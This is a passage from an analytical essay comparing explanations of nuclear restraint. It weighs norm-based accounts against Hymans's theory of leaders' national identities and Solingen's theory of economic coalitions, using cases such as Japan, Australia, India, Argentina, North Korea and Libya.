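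Rublee concludes that the regime needs strengthening, because states that have held back may reconsider without its social pressures. The advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with a finding that officials were persuaded, since officials who had really stopped wanting the bomb would need that pressure less.

### Japan's "nuclear allergy"

Commentators often describe Japan's rejection of nuclear weapons as an allergy, a public revulsion that began with Hiroshima and Nagasaki and rules out weighing the bomb's advantages and risks. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Japan should therefore be the state most likely to have absorbed a norm against the bomb.

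Wan and Solingen (2015), in *Why do States Pursue Nuclear Weapons (or Not)*, a survey of the research, cite Japan's secret studies of the nuclear option as a reason to doubt that it had absorbed such a norm. Sato's own government had one prepared between 1967 and 1970. The experts who wrote it found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons but advised against it because of the expense, the likely alarm abroad and public opposition at home. Officials who found the bomb unthinkable would have had no reason to order such a study, and its objections are mostly about consequences.

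The study does not show that public feeling was unimportant, however. Domestic opposition was among the reasons against a bomb, so the norm put political pressure on the government even if the experts did not believe in it themselves. The Japanese public may have been persuaded while some of its leaders merely conformed. Rublee's labels fit such a divided country awkwardly because they describe only the policymakers. The labels also have different implications for Japan's future, since leaders who conform would follow the public if it changed its mind.

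The evidence for identification is weaker. A country that copied the United States would build nuclear weapons. Japan instead followed American wishes, and may have done so out of habit and attachment, but it may equally have been acting prudently as an ally that relied on American protection. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons examines how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba came to join the NPT, and credits American influence in each case rather than security, ideas of fairness or domestic economic interests. Gibbons argues that the United States needs little more than diplomacy to bring in states already closely tied to it, but must use inducements or coordinated pressure on holdouts. Rublee could therefore interpret a friendly conversation between Japanese and American officials as evidence of identification, while Gibbons could interpret the same conversation as evidence of American influence.

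Hughes (2011) gives a longer list of reasons for restraint in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. None of them yet feared being abandoned by the United States, or dragged into a war by it, strongly enough to build a bomb. They had few economic interests in building one, would have suffered abroad for doing so, and could have produced only a poor substitute for American nuclear protection. In Hughes's account, national pride and identity tempted them to build the bomb, and domestic pressure to respect the norm held that temptation in check. This usefully corrects the idea of a nuclear allergy, because the same population can feel both the bomb's attraction and the objection to it. It also means that Japan's restraint had several causes, each of which might have been enough, so the fact that Japan has not built a bomb does not show that the norm was the decisive cause.

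### Not using the bomb and not acquiring it

Wan and Solingen argue more generally that the evidence is far better for a norm against using nuclear weapons than for a norm against acquiring them. Writers on nuclear norms sometimes conflate the two, but Muller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, list constraints on use, political restraint, nonproliferation and disarmament as four separate sets of norms. A government could accept one set and reject another. Britain has kept its nuclear arsenal for over seventy years without using a nuclear weapon in war.

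Non-use is easier to study than non-acquisition because nuclear powers certainly have the means to use the bomb. They have fought long wars against non-nuclear opponents and accepted stalemate or defeat without using their nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains this restraint less well than it explains the peace between the superpowers. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces the taboo against use to a worldwide antinuclear movement, the efforts of non-nuclear states and Cold War power politics. Even here the evidence is indirect. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on the future of non-use, notes that the subject is largely theoretical and that forecasts depend on explaining why past leaders held back.

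A state may not have acquired the bomb because it lacked the money, the plutonium or the need. Researchers have to show that it could have built one and had some reason to want it before they can count its restraint as evidence for a norm.

The norm against acquisition is also unusual because most international norms support the legal equality of states, while this one divides them into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. A policy memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, points out this difference and suggests calling the rule a "conditional norm" to explain why so many states accepted it. A conditional commitment would be weaker than the revulsion that the word "taboo" implies. Governments that accepted the rule in return for something, such as reactor technology or progress on disarmament, might feel entitled to withdraw if they did not get it. Activists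 have already helped win the support of 122 states for a different rule, a treaty that makes all nuclear weapons illegal.

Wan and Solingen's other piece of evidence is the reaction to the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998. The UN Security Council condemned the tests, and the United States imposed sanctions, as its law required, but began easing them within months. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, agreed to let India buy reactor fuel and technology although it had never joined the NPT. Wan and Solingen argue that if acquiring the bomb were shameful, the two countries should have faced more serious consequences.

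### Can a norm survive being broken?

Defenders of the norm reply that a norm can exist even if people often break it. Theft does not show that a society has no norm against stealing, and how thieves and their neighbours behave afterwards is better evidence. Uppsala University (2026) says the nonproliferation norm has shaped state decisions for many decades, and on this view it can count sanctions against proliferators as enforcement of that norm. Offenders' excuses are also evidence. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and Iran has long said that it does not want them.

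This is a good answer to anyone who treats a single violation as proof that the norm is empty, but it is less effective against Wan and Solingen, who had pointed to the weak response as well as the tests. We would expect mild punishment if other governments disliked the tests but did not care enough to give up trade and cooperation with India for long. Excuses and concealment also have practical uses. A government may hide a programme to avoid sanctions or an air strike, whether or not it feels any shame. India and Pakistan had also never joined the NPT, so their tests did not violate it and are little evidence of how well the treaty restrains its members.

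The reply also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because its defenders could count every case of compliance as evidence for the norm and dismiss every violation as a mere breach. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand what a failing norm would look like. Reasonable signs would be governments acquiring the bomb openly and without excuses, and other governments not objecting. India came close to the first in 1998, when its government proudly announced its nuclear tests and declared the country a nuclear-weapon state. But the Security Council condemned the tests, which is evidence against the second.

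The norm and India's neighbours had barely changed in the few years before 1998. Prime ministers had kept the nuclear option open without testing again after 1974, until Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered tests within weeks of taking office in 1998. A norm that every government faces cannot explain that difference, so Hymans looks for an explanation in the leaders themselves.

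## The case that leaders' ideas of the nation decide

*The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2006) asks why any state has built the bomb, whereas most writing on proliferation asks why so few have. No government can predict whether the bomb will make its country safer, since a small arsenal might deter an enemy, have no effect on it or provoke it to attack first. Hymans argues that, given this uncertainty, leaders rely on a settled idea of their nation, and that few hold an idea that makes the bomb attractive. He therefore regards restraint as normal and doubts that the NPT explains much of it. Even before the mid-1970s, when the treaty began to influence governments' plans, many more states could have built the bomb than did.

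### Four ideas of the nation

Hymans calls this idea a national identity conception, which he defines in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of the book, as a leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks compared with others. Leaders bring this conception into office, and setbacks need not change it. De Gaulle admitted that France sometimes fell short, but he blamed the French and still held that "France cannot be France without greatness".

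Leaders form their idea of the nation by comparing it with a rival, which may be one country, a bloc or foreigners in general. Hymans calls leaders "sportsmanlike" if they see the nation and its rival as members of a wider community, though the two may still compete hard, as Olympic teams do. Leaders who see only two opposed sides are "oppositional". Leaders also differ over the nation's rank. Those who think it at least equal to the rival are "nationalist", and those who think it naturally lower are "subaltern".

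| | Nation and rival share a wider community | Nation stands against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal or superior to the rival** | Sportsmanlike nationalist: feels pride, wants an independent nuclear industry and resists the NPT, but does not want the bomb | Oppositional nationalist: feels fear and pride, and wants the bomb |
| **Beneath the rival** | Sportsmanlike subaltern: feels neither, and is content with the treaty | Oppositional subaltern: feels fear, and seeks a stronger ally's nuclear protection |

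Hymans draws on psychology to explain why leaders must feel both fear and pride to seek nuclear weapons. Fear makes leaders overestimate a threat, think about it more crudely and hurry to act. Frightened people also want to calm themselves, so a leader may want a powerful weapon even if it does not reduce the danger. But frightened leaders who think their country is weak will doubt that it can build a reliable deterrent, and will worry that trying would drive its allies away. They instead ask a strong ally for protection, and keep asking for firmer promises.

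Proud leaders overrate what their country can do, underrate the risk of accidents and prefer to act alone even when help would serve them better. But proud leaders who are not also afraid have no reason to provoke a rival by building a bomb.

Hymans expects an oppositional nationalist to decide quickly, and with little analysis, to build the bomb. He thinks such a leader's arrival in office is almost enough for that decision, provided the state has some nuclear experience and fairly intense dealings with the rival, and the leader has reasonable control of the government. Few national leaders combine this fear and pride, so he expects most states that could build the bomb to abstain.

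### Measuring identity from speeches

Hymans scores leaders by how they talk about the outside world in major speeches, because the theory would be circular if he identified oppositional nationalists by their wish for the bomb. The *Appendix* to his book tells coders to work paragraph by paragraph, rely on explicit wording, and count references to foreign communities and to wider groups that include the speaker's own country, such as NATO for an American. The foreign actor that appears in the most paragraphs is normally the rival.

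Hymans then calculates two scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Opposition = paragraphs that mention the rival ÷ (those paragraphs + paragraphs that mention a community including both sides).
- Nationalism = paragraphs that mention the rival alone ÷ (those paragraphs + paragraphs that mention the rival together with a wider community to which the nation belongs).

The reasoning is that a leader who often speaks of a community shared with the rival will find it hard to see the two sides simply as enemies, while a leader who mentions a wider group whenever the rival comes up may lack the confidence to face that rival alone.

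Hymans (2008), in *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities*, applied the method to North Korea's New Year statements from 1975 to 2008. He treated foreigners in general as the rival. From 2006 to 2008, foreigners appeared in 99 paragraphs and the world community in 14, so Kim Jong Il's opposition score was 99 ÷ 113, or 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.94. His nationalism score was 0.89. His father, Kim Il Sung, had an opposition score of 0.54 in the late 1980s, when the statements mentioned the world community much more often. Yet North Korea first tried to separate plutonium in 1989, so a falling score is not evidence that a government is losing interest in the bomb.

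### Australia, France and India

Australia is a useful case because several leaders in a row faced the same feared enemy, communist China. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) traces their policies. Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, thought Australia could not defend itself without its "great and powerful friends". In 1950 he agreed to let Britain test nuclear weapons in Australia without consulting his cabinet or asking for anything in return. In June 1961 the military chiefs warned that China might explode a bomb by the end of the year. A week later the cabinet authorised Menzies to ask Britain to recognise an obligation to supply nuclear weapons if Australia ever needed them. But he never sought an Australian bomb, even after China's first test in 1964. Australia instead sent troops to Vietnam and hosted US military facilities, partly to tie the United States to its defence.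 In Hymans's later terms, Menzies was an oppositional subaltern.

John Gorton, who became prime minister in early 1968, shared the fear of China but believed Australia could stand up to it. With Philip Baxter, the head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, he promoted a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could also have made plutonium for weapons. Officials estimated that a reactor programme able to supply 30 fission bombs a year would cost A$144 million. Gorton reluctantly signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it. He lost office in March 1971, and his successor, William McMahon, shelved the reactor. Gough Whitlam's Labor government ratified the treaty in January 1973, the month after it took office.

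Hymans argues that Australia's strategic position hardly changed in these years. Defenders of the security explanation could reply that its allies became less dependable, since Britain was reducing its forces in Asia and President Richard Nixon told US allies in 1969 to take more responsibility for their own defence. But that cannot explain the disagreement at a Defence Committee meeting in March 1968. James Plimsoll, the top official at the Department of External Affairs, argued that Australia could not build a credible deterrent and had to stay close to the United States. Gorton's principal secretary and Baxter replied that it could build one if it wanted. All three were considering the same enemy and the same allies, but they disagreed about what Australia was capable of.

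The speech scores fit Australia less well. Hymans scored six prime ministers on about thirty years of foreign policy speeches. Gorton scored as a clear oppositional nationalist, but so did McMahon, who stopped Gorton's programme. Hymans judges from a fuller study of McMahon that the score is misleading. He may be right, but the scores are a much weaker independent check on the theory if the researcher can overrule them when they contradict it.

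Australia is also a weak test because it helped to shape the theory. In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2021) recalls starting his fieldwork with the hypothesis that leaders who fear and hate an enemy will seek the bomb. He found that every Australian prime minister from Menzies to McMahon feared Asian communism, but only Gorton pushed hard for a bomb. Hymans then added pride as a second dimension.

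The change also led Hymans to reinterpret the French case. He concluded that until the mid-1950s, French nationalists who wanted the bomb and pro-European politicians who opposed it had feared Germany equally but disagreed about whether France could stand up to it alone. He dates the French decision to 1954, when Mendès-France started secret weapons research. The usual security account instead treats the Soviet Union as the threat that mattered.

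Hymans estimates that India could have built a bomb from 1958, but he dates its decision to build one to 1998. Vajpayee decided on nuclear tests within days of taking office, although a panel his own government had set up to study the question had barely begun work. The decision almost brought down his coalition. Hymans expects such haste from an oppositional nationalist, and it is hard to reconcile with a careful response to a threat.

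Hymans admits that the date is open to dispute. India had exploded a device in 1974, and some scholars credit it with an undeclared arsenal from the 1980s. Hymans answers that the 1998 tests would not have shaken the region as they did if they had merely revealed what everyone knew. That is a fair point about the tests' importance, but Vajpayee could act within weeks only because earlier governments had funded the work. Hymans still has to explain why leaders who did not want the bomb had brought India so close to it. He would answer that proud leaders without much fear still want advanced nuclear technology, an argument he makes most fully about Argentina.

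### Did Argentina ever want the bomb?

Argentina spent decades developing its own nuclear technology, refused to put all of it under international inspection and for many years stayed outside the NPT. Many writers concluded that the military government of 1976 to 1983 was seeking a bomb. Solingen counts Argentina among the inward-looking states with nuclear ambitions. In *Author's Response*, Solingen explains that leaders who reject the world economy have less reason to avoid the consequences of acquiring the bomb.

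Hymans's chapter *Argentina's nuclear ambition* argues that Argentina had no ambition to build nuclear weapons. It classes a long line of Argentine presidents, from different parties and kinds of regime, as sportsmanlike nationalists. They wanted nuclear independence and resented a treaty that favoured the existing nuclear powers, but did not fear their rivals enough to want a weapon. Foreign pressure before the 1990s mainly made them keener to obtain the technologies the United States was trying to deny them.

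Hymans had gone to Argentina expecting to confirm that the military government had pursued the bomb. At his home in Buenos Aires, a senior nuclear official showed him a box of secret documents from the period that he kept in the basement. They included minutes of high-level meetings, detailed budgets and plans of nuclear plants, and they persuaded Hymans that Argentina had never pursued a bomb.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales had already argued in 1999 that the country's nuclear programme was always peaceful. *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), a letter replying to Carasales, accepts that no president ever signed an order to develop nuclear weapons but doubts that this means there was no weapons programme.

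Hymans's documents are better evidence than the absence of an order. But they came from one official, who had an interest in showing that the programme was peaceful. Hymans also reports that the military government considered the bomb a "strategic absurdity". His source is a 1995 article in an Argentine naval journal, published twelve years after that government fell.

Solingen and Hymans could both be partly right, because a government can want the option of a bomb without wanting the bomb. Hymans accepts that sportsmanlike nationalists know their technology could later be used to build one. If the option was all that Argentina had, in the 1990s it gave up something its leaders had not planned to use. Its renunciation would then be weak evidence that economic opening or outside pressure can make a government drop a weapon it wants.

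The case also raises a difficulty for Hymans. If generals and elected presidents all held the same idea of Argentina, and much of society shared it, the country's political culture explains its restraint just as well as any leader's idea of the nation does.

### How much can one leader explain?

In *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008) reviewed Hymans's book together with Solingen's. They placed both at the forefront of proliferation research, but found in them "a tendency to overinterpret evidence". They contrasted Hymans's emphasis on the individual leader with Solingen's on the ruling coalition, and noted that the two scholars differ in how open they are to explanations that combine several causes.

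Hymans can defend the emphasis on one person because governments usually keep nuclear programmes secret and under the top leader's control, even in democracies where a cabinet or parliament limits what that leader can do elsewhere. Vajpayee had this freedom, but opponents within Gorton's own government made him accept the NPT signature. Baxter wanted a Canadian reactor, the most useful one for making weapons, but the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists recommended a British one. Gorton then lost office before the cabinet had made a final decision on the project. Australia's restraint in those years therefore owed more to the people around the prime minister than to his identity. Hymans allows for this, since he claims only to explain which leaders decide to seek the bomb, not whether their states get one.

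The charge of overinterpretation is harder to answer. Published coding rules and confidence intervals help, because other researchers can repeat the counts, but they cannot show that leaders believe what they say in their speeches. Hymans has independent support in Kim Il Sung's case, since the archives of North Korea's communist allies record North Korean officials' private interest in nuclear weapons from the early 1960s. For Kim Jong Il he had only unsigned newspaper editorials, and he concedes that this evidence is "less than solid".

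Leah and Lyon (2010), in *Three visions of the bomb*, object to the tidy sequence of identities in his history of Australia. They note that the country has hosted facilities central to the command of US nuclear forces since the 1960s and has also belonged to a nuclear-free zone for over twenty years. In their view, several visions of nuclear weapons existed in Australia at the same time. This objection is stronger against the 2000 article, which describes one national identity replacing the others, than against the book, whose argument depends only on what each leader believed.

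### A change of leader or a change of threat

If Hymans is right, a new leader can change a country's nuclear policy while its enemies and allies stay the same. Foreign governments should then pay attention to what ambitious politicians say long before they take power. In 1957, more than ten years before he had the power to act on his view, Gorton told the Australian Senate that the country should not rely solely on nuclear weapons held by Britain and the United States. The theory also implies that rewards and penalties will have little effect on an oppositional nationalist's basic aim, though they may change how quickly the leader pursues it.

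In 2008 Hymans correctly predicted that North Korea would not fully disarm while Kim Jong Il remained in power. He also suspected, wrongly, that such a badly managed state might never build a usable arsenal. That suspicion rested on a separate argument about how dictatorships run large technical projects.

The correct prediction is only weak evidence for identity over security, since anyone who thought North Korea felt threatened could have made it. The archives are more useful because they show that North Korea wanted the bomb well before it lost Soviet support at the end of the Cold War, which counts against explaining the programme by that loss. But North Korea had fought the United States in the early 1950s, so it had reasons for fear in the 1960s too.

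Even a reliable measure of leaders' identities would not predict who will lead. Gorton's views were on the public record, but he became prime minister because Harold Holt died in a swimming accident in December 1967.

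## The case that outward-looking economic coalitions forgo the bomb

Chance can replace a leader suddenly, but the groups that keep a government in power usually change more slowly. Solingen argues that governments whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment tend to give up the bomb, while those whose supporters depend on protected industry and the state tend to keep the option open. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) applied this argument to South Asia, the Koreas, the Middle East, Argentina and Brazil. *Nuclear Logics* (Solingen 2009), first published in 2007, developed it through nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East.

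The 1994 article starts from the observation that threats to survival did not explain when countries changed their nuclear policies. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel had feared for their survival for about thirty years, yet some of them changed their policies while the threat stayed much the same. Democracy did not explain such changes either. Military rulers in Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up nuclear weapons.

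### Who belongs to each coalition

An outward-looking coalition includes exporters, people who can easily move their money abroad, and large banks and companies that can survive without state protection. Skilled workers in exporting firms often support it, as do many scientists, managers and other professionals. Inside the government, its strongest members are usually the finance ministry and the central bank. The coalition keeps power through economic growth. That growth requires foreign customers, loans and technology, so the coalition needs a good reputation with foreign governments and lenders.

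Such a coalition doesn't have to be democratic or believe in free markets. South Korea's military government directed much of the economy while pushing firms to export. Solingen therefore called these coalitions "liberalizing" rather than liberal in 1994, and later "internationalizing".

An inward-looking coalition includes firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers, many small businesses and politicians who hand out jobs in state enterprises. Armed forces that import their weapons may join because economic reform threatens their budgets. In the Middle East and South Asia, radical religious movements often join. Leaders hold these groups together with protection, subsidies and state jobs, and justify the cost by appealing to self-reliance and warning of foreign enemies. Juan Perón's government in Argentina relied on small manufacturers, state companies and trade unions,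 and rejected foreign loans and membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In the early 1950s, Perón announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by the physicist who ran the nuclear programme.

Few governments fit either description exactly, because most mix protection with some openness. In Argentina, the two camps were so evenly matched for decades that neither could keep its policies in place for long.

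### What a bomb programme costs an outward-looking coalition

A weapons programme can frighten foreign investors and lenders, who may expect sanctions or a regional crisis. In 1992 Japan held up a $400 million loan to Pakistan because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. Since the 1970s, US law and agreements among nuclear suppliers have also restricted the technology that a suspected proliferator can buy. These penalties create new opponents of the bomb at home. For example, a previously indifferent company that needs advanced foreign computers may start to oppose nuclear weapons when its government's refusal to renounce them stops the delivery.

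Neighbours may also respond to a programme with weapons of their own, and the resulting tension can disrupt trade and force the government to spend more on defence. In Solingen's account, Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, feared that nuclear weapons would cause trouble at home, in the region and with its trading partners, and so slow the growth on which its rule depended.

A weapons programme also uses money that reformers want for other purposes. By one estimate, it would have taken three-quarters of the spending in India's proposed fourth five-year plan. The estimate must have been for a sizeable arsenal, since a few simple bombs would have cost far less. But a government trying to cut its deficit and control inflation would find even a smaller programme hard to justify to lenders.

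Finally, a reforming government that leaves a nuclear programme alone is funding its own political opponents. In the lecture slides *Why have some states opted for nuclear weapons*, Solingen describes nuclear programmes as natural allies of inward-looking coalitions because they employ a large technical bureaucracy, escape normal control of their budgets and provide achievements, real or imaginary, for nationalist leaders to celebrate. In Argentina, the navy had protected the nuclear programme for more than 35 years when President Carlos Menem, who was opening the economy, put the programme under a planning director whose main aim was to privatise it.

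This domestic cost is the main difference between Solingen's argument and the claim that foreigners bribe or punish states into restraint. If foreign governments stopped caring about proliferation, investors and exporters would have much less to fear from a bomb programme, but a finance minister would still have reason to close an expensive state enterprise run by political rivals. However, cutting a nuclear programme does not show that a reforming government was rejecting the bomb, since it may have been cutting state spending in general. This is a particular problem in the case of Argentina, where Hymans doubts that anyone was seeking a bomb.

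### Why defiance costs an inward-looking coalition less

A country that trades little has less to lose from sanctions. The government's supporters may even gain, because sanctions keep out competing imports, and its leaders can blame foreigners for shortages. Solingen therefore warns that broad sanctions and exclusion from international bodies sometimes help uncompromising leaders rally the country behind them.

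North Korea comes closest to the pure inward-looking type. In *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (East Asia Forum, 2017), Solingen traced the country's pursuit of nuclear weapons to the 1950s and to *juche*, the ruling Kim family's doctrine of extreme self-reliance. The weapons helped the Kims justify the hardship that most North Koreans endured. The family also saw them as protection against an uprising like those that removed the communist rulers of Eastern Europe.

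It is less clear why a bomb would protect a dictator from an uprising. The bomb might deter foreign armies from helping the rebels, but in that case the regime is also worried about external security. Solingen's explanation and the security explanation overlap here, although they differ on whose survival is at stake.

Few inward-looking governments are as isolated as North Korea. Iraq and Libya protected their industries and promoted self-reliance, but they funded this by exporting oil. Sanctions on oil could therefore hurt them badly, even though few of their other businesses depended on foreign markets. Solingen recommends different packages of sanctions and rewards for energy-rich and energy-poor countries.

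Foreign money can also affect which coalition survives. In the 1994 article, Solingen suggests that North Korean officials who favoured economic reform lost influence when promised economic ties with the United States, South Korea and Japan never came. The military and the nuclear establishment gained influence, and in March 1993 the government announced that it would leave the NPT. By 2017 Solingen was more doubtful that the regime had ever meant to trade its weapons for aid. The two readings support different policies, since more aid might have strengthened real reformers but would have achieved little if the Kims were never willing to disarm.

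### Where the argument applies

Solingen limits the argument to choices made after the NPT took effect. From then on, governments considering the bomb faced roughly the same treaty and an increasingly connected world economy, so something else must explain why their policies differed. This also excludes the first five nuclear powers, whose decisions Solingen attributes almost entirely to their military rivalry.

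Whether an outward-looking coalition renounces nuclear weapons also depends heavily on the country's neighbours. Argentina and Brazil both had governments committed to opening their economies when they jointly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990, so neither had to do so alone. Israel's Labor Party drew support from exporters and high-technology firms, and many of its leaders favoured a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. But while Arab governments refused to recognise Israel, no Labor government could have expected to survive politically if it proposed giving up the country's weapons unilaterally.

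The argument is also weaker for states that already have the bomb. They have paid for the programme and may have endured the sanctions, and a government that gives up weapons can be accused of selling out to foreigners. Solingen sets Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan apart because they had nuclear weapons on their soil when they became independent. Still, South Africa gave up an existing arsenal, and Solingen counts its acceptance of the NPT in 1991 in favour of the theory.

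Even within these limits, Solingen claims to have found only "a pattern, not an infallible rule". According to the Wilson Center's summary of a talk, *Book Launch--Nuclear Logics*, she describes the domestic approach as a rule of thumb rather than a theory as such.

### Nine countries in two regions

*Nuclear Logics* compares four East Asian countries with five in the Middle East.

| Country | Ruling coalition | Nuclear policy |
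|---|---|---|
| Japan | Outward-looking | Studied the bomb, rejected it and ratified the NPT in 1976 |
| South Korea | Outward-looking | Began a secret programme, but ratified the NPT in 1975 and later stopped |
| Taiwan | Outward-looking | Worked secretly towards a weapons option until 1988 |
| North Korea | Inward-looking | Joined the NPT, left it and built the bomb |
| Egypt | Inward-looking under Nasser, more open under Sadat | Considered the bomb under Nasser and ratified the NPT in 1981 |
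| Iran | Fairly open under the shah, inward-looking after 1979 | Joined the NPT under the shah and later worked secretly on weapons |
| Iraq | Inward-looking | Ran a secret programme as an NPT member until inspectors dismantled it |
| Israel | State-led at first, more open from the late 1960s | Built the bomb and has never joined the NPT |
| Libya | Inward-looking, with limited opening by 2003 | Ran a secret programme and gave it up in 2003 |

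East Asian countries have usually renounced the bomb since the late 1960s, and North Korea is the exception. Among Middle Eastern countries known or suspected to have sought nuclear weapons, Egypt is the exception in having renounced them. These exceptions count against explaining either pattern by something the whole region shares. North Korea is close to the same great powers as South Korea, but its rulers rejected the world economy. Egypt faced a nuclear-armed neighbour, but President Anwar Sadat began opening the economy in 1974, the year Egypt and Iran first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

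But the regions also differed in their alliances. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on American protection, which Iraq, Libya and revolutionary Iran lacked. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of trade from that of alliances, particularly where the same government chose both.

Solingen's boldest claim is that no state has fully and effectively given up its nuclear ambitions under an inward-looking coalition. The word "effectively" excludes two states that joined the NPT. Iraq ratified the treaty and secretly broke it. North Korea joined in 1985, after a weak attempt at economic reform and under pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, but then resisted full inspection. Excluding both is reasonable, since neither had stopped seeking the bomb. Iraq's later disarmament is not a counterexample either, because foreigners imposed it.

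The reverse claim, that outward-looking coalitions give up the bomb, is less secure. In 1994 Solingen expected Israel to become more willing to accept a nuclear-weapon-free zone because Labor had returned to power two years earlier. Israel has since become a major exporter of advanced technology but has kept its arsenal. Its hostile neighbours and existing weapons both place it outside the conditions in which the theory works best. That excuses the failed forecast, but it also means the theory explains little about one of its nine cases.

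### Did South Korea and Taiwan simply obey the United States?

One objection to the East Asian half of the comparison is that the United States forced South Korea and Taiwan to stop. Solingen accepts that the pressure was considerable, but points out that superpower pressure and protection failed elsewhere, including in Pakistan and North Korea. The analyst Joseph Yager had asked why Taiwan's government gave in "so readily" to American demands. Solingen answers that its rulers needed export markets, foreign investment and nuclear technology, and were building up large foreign currency reserves to offset the island's diplomatic isolation.

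The same reasoning applies to Park's South Korea. Its economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year and depended on American and Japanese loans and markets. The country imported its oil, and the government hoped Western-supplied nuclear power stations would reduce that need. A break with the United States would have endangered the growth that kept Park in power. In Solingen's view, the government's economic strategy also helps to explain why it had chosen an alliance with the United States, while North Korea chose self-reliance.

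This explains well why the threats worked, but not why the programmes began. South Korea was already growing through exports when Park began seeking a bomb, and he refused American requests for months before giving up the French reprocessing plant. Taiwan's government did not really yield "readily" either. Burr's documents show it making promises and then resuming suspicious work over about fifteen years, while its exports boomed. An outward-looking government may risk a secret programme if it can retreat when caught, because most of the economic costs come only after discovery.

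Solingen can argue that Pakistan kept its nuclear programme because its rulers depended less on exporters than Taiwan's did. But the United States also put less pressure on Pakistan than on Taiwan, and either difference could explain the outcome.

Japan provides better evidence that economic interests can restrain a government without foreign threats. It made its main decisions about the NPT in the 1970s, when its leaders had serious doubts about the US alliance. President Nixon and other US officials signalled that they might tolerate, and perhaps welcome, a Japanese bomb. Japan's conservative governments still kept to the Yoshida doctrine of relying on the United States for defence and concentrating on economic growth.

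But Solingen claims only that this strategy held together Japan's other reasons for abstaining, not that it decided the matter alone. That judgement is plausible, but the case cannot confirm it, because those other reasons might have been enough without the strategy.

### The danger of choosing the label afterwards

Most governments mix openness with protection, so a researcher who already knows the outcome can emphasise whichever side fits it. The military governments of Brazil and Argentina borrowed abroad and encouraged exports, but also protected domestic industry. They refused to join the NPT but did not build a bomb. Solingen calls their economic policy a hybrid and finds their nuclear policy equally mixed. But a mixed coalition could have explained almost any outcome short of a nuclear test.

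Weak coalitions create a similar difficulty. Solingen suggested that India's reforming government declined to commit to disarmament in the early 1990s because it was too weak to risk being accused of surrendering to foreigners. She also suggested that Brazil's government still opposed the NPT while opening the economy because it was buying off nationalists and the armed forces. Either explanation may be right, but testing them would require a measure of the reformers' strength that does not depend on their nuclear policy, such as their seats in parliament or their success in cutting tariffs.

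Solingen recognises that the theory must be falsifiable and describes four possible futures, two of which would count against it because outward-looking governments build the bomb or inward-looking ones really give it up. Solingen also warns that outward-looking leaders could lose credibility in a global recession, lose power to protectionists, or miscalculate by appealing to nationalism. A sceptic would need to know in advance which of these events count as a change of coalition and which would refute the theory.

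### India's tests in 1998

India tested nuclear weapons seven years after it began a major opening of its economy. From 1991 the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao courted foreign investors, borrowed from the World Bank and the IMF, and reduced support for state industry. India therefore seems to be a counterexample to the claim that economic opening leads to nuclear restraint.

Solingen's best answer is in the 1994 article, which described the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then the main opposition, as inward-looking four years before the tests. The label therefore could not have been invented to fit them. According to the article, the party wanted to ban foreign loans, investment and imports, and to build and deploy nuclear weapons. It was gaining support from industries that feared foreign competition, including carmakers and food processors. Its leader, L. K. Advani, had said in 1993 that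 India would go nuclear when the BJP came to power, and India did so within weeks of Vajpayee taking office.

The BJP's conduct in office fits the label less well. Vajpayee's government continued to open the economy, for example by letting foreign companies into the insurance market and selling state enterprises. The BJP's predecessor, the Jana Sangh, had called for the bomb decades earlier. The party's nationalism may therefore explain its nuclear policy better than the interests of protected manufacturers do.

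Rao's record is a further problem. While courting foreign investors, his government kept the weapons programme going and, in late 1995, prepared a nuclear test. It called off the test after American satellites detected the work and the United States objected. Solingen could point out that a reforming government had more to lose from sanctions, which may be why it stopped.

India also suffered less for its tests than outward-looking governments might have feared. In 1994 Solingen thought other countries were becoming less willing to trade freely with a state that rejected their rules on security. Yet the United States soon eased its sanctions on India, and the nuclear suppliers later made an exception for it. A country with a large market may escape penalties that would ruin a smaller exporter. If so, fear of economic isolation should restrain South Korea more than India, even if equally outward-looking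 coalitions govern both.

### Libya's renunciation in 2003

Muammar Qaddafi had governed Libya for more than thirty years through state control, oil revenue and hostility to the West. Carnegie Endowment (2004) links his pursuit of nuclear and chemical weapons to his ambition to lead the Arab world. He gave up the programme in December 2003. Either he was still an inward-looking leader at the time, which would contradict Solingen's boldest claim, or he had already changed his economic policy.

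There are some signs of a change in Libya. The UN imposed sanctions on the country in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and even Italy and Germany, which had close economic ties with Libya, supported them. According to the Center for American Progress, Qaddafi's economic advisers began pressing him in the late 1990s to revive the economy quickly. In June 2003 he appointed Shukri Ghanem, an economist who favoured privatisation, as prime minister.

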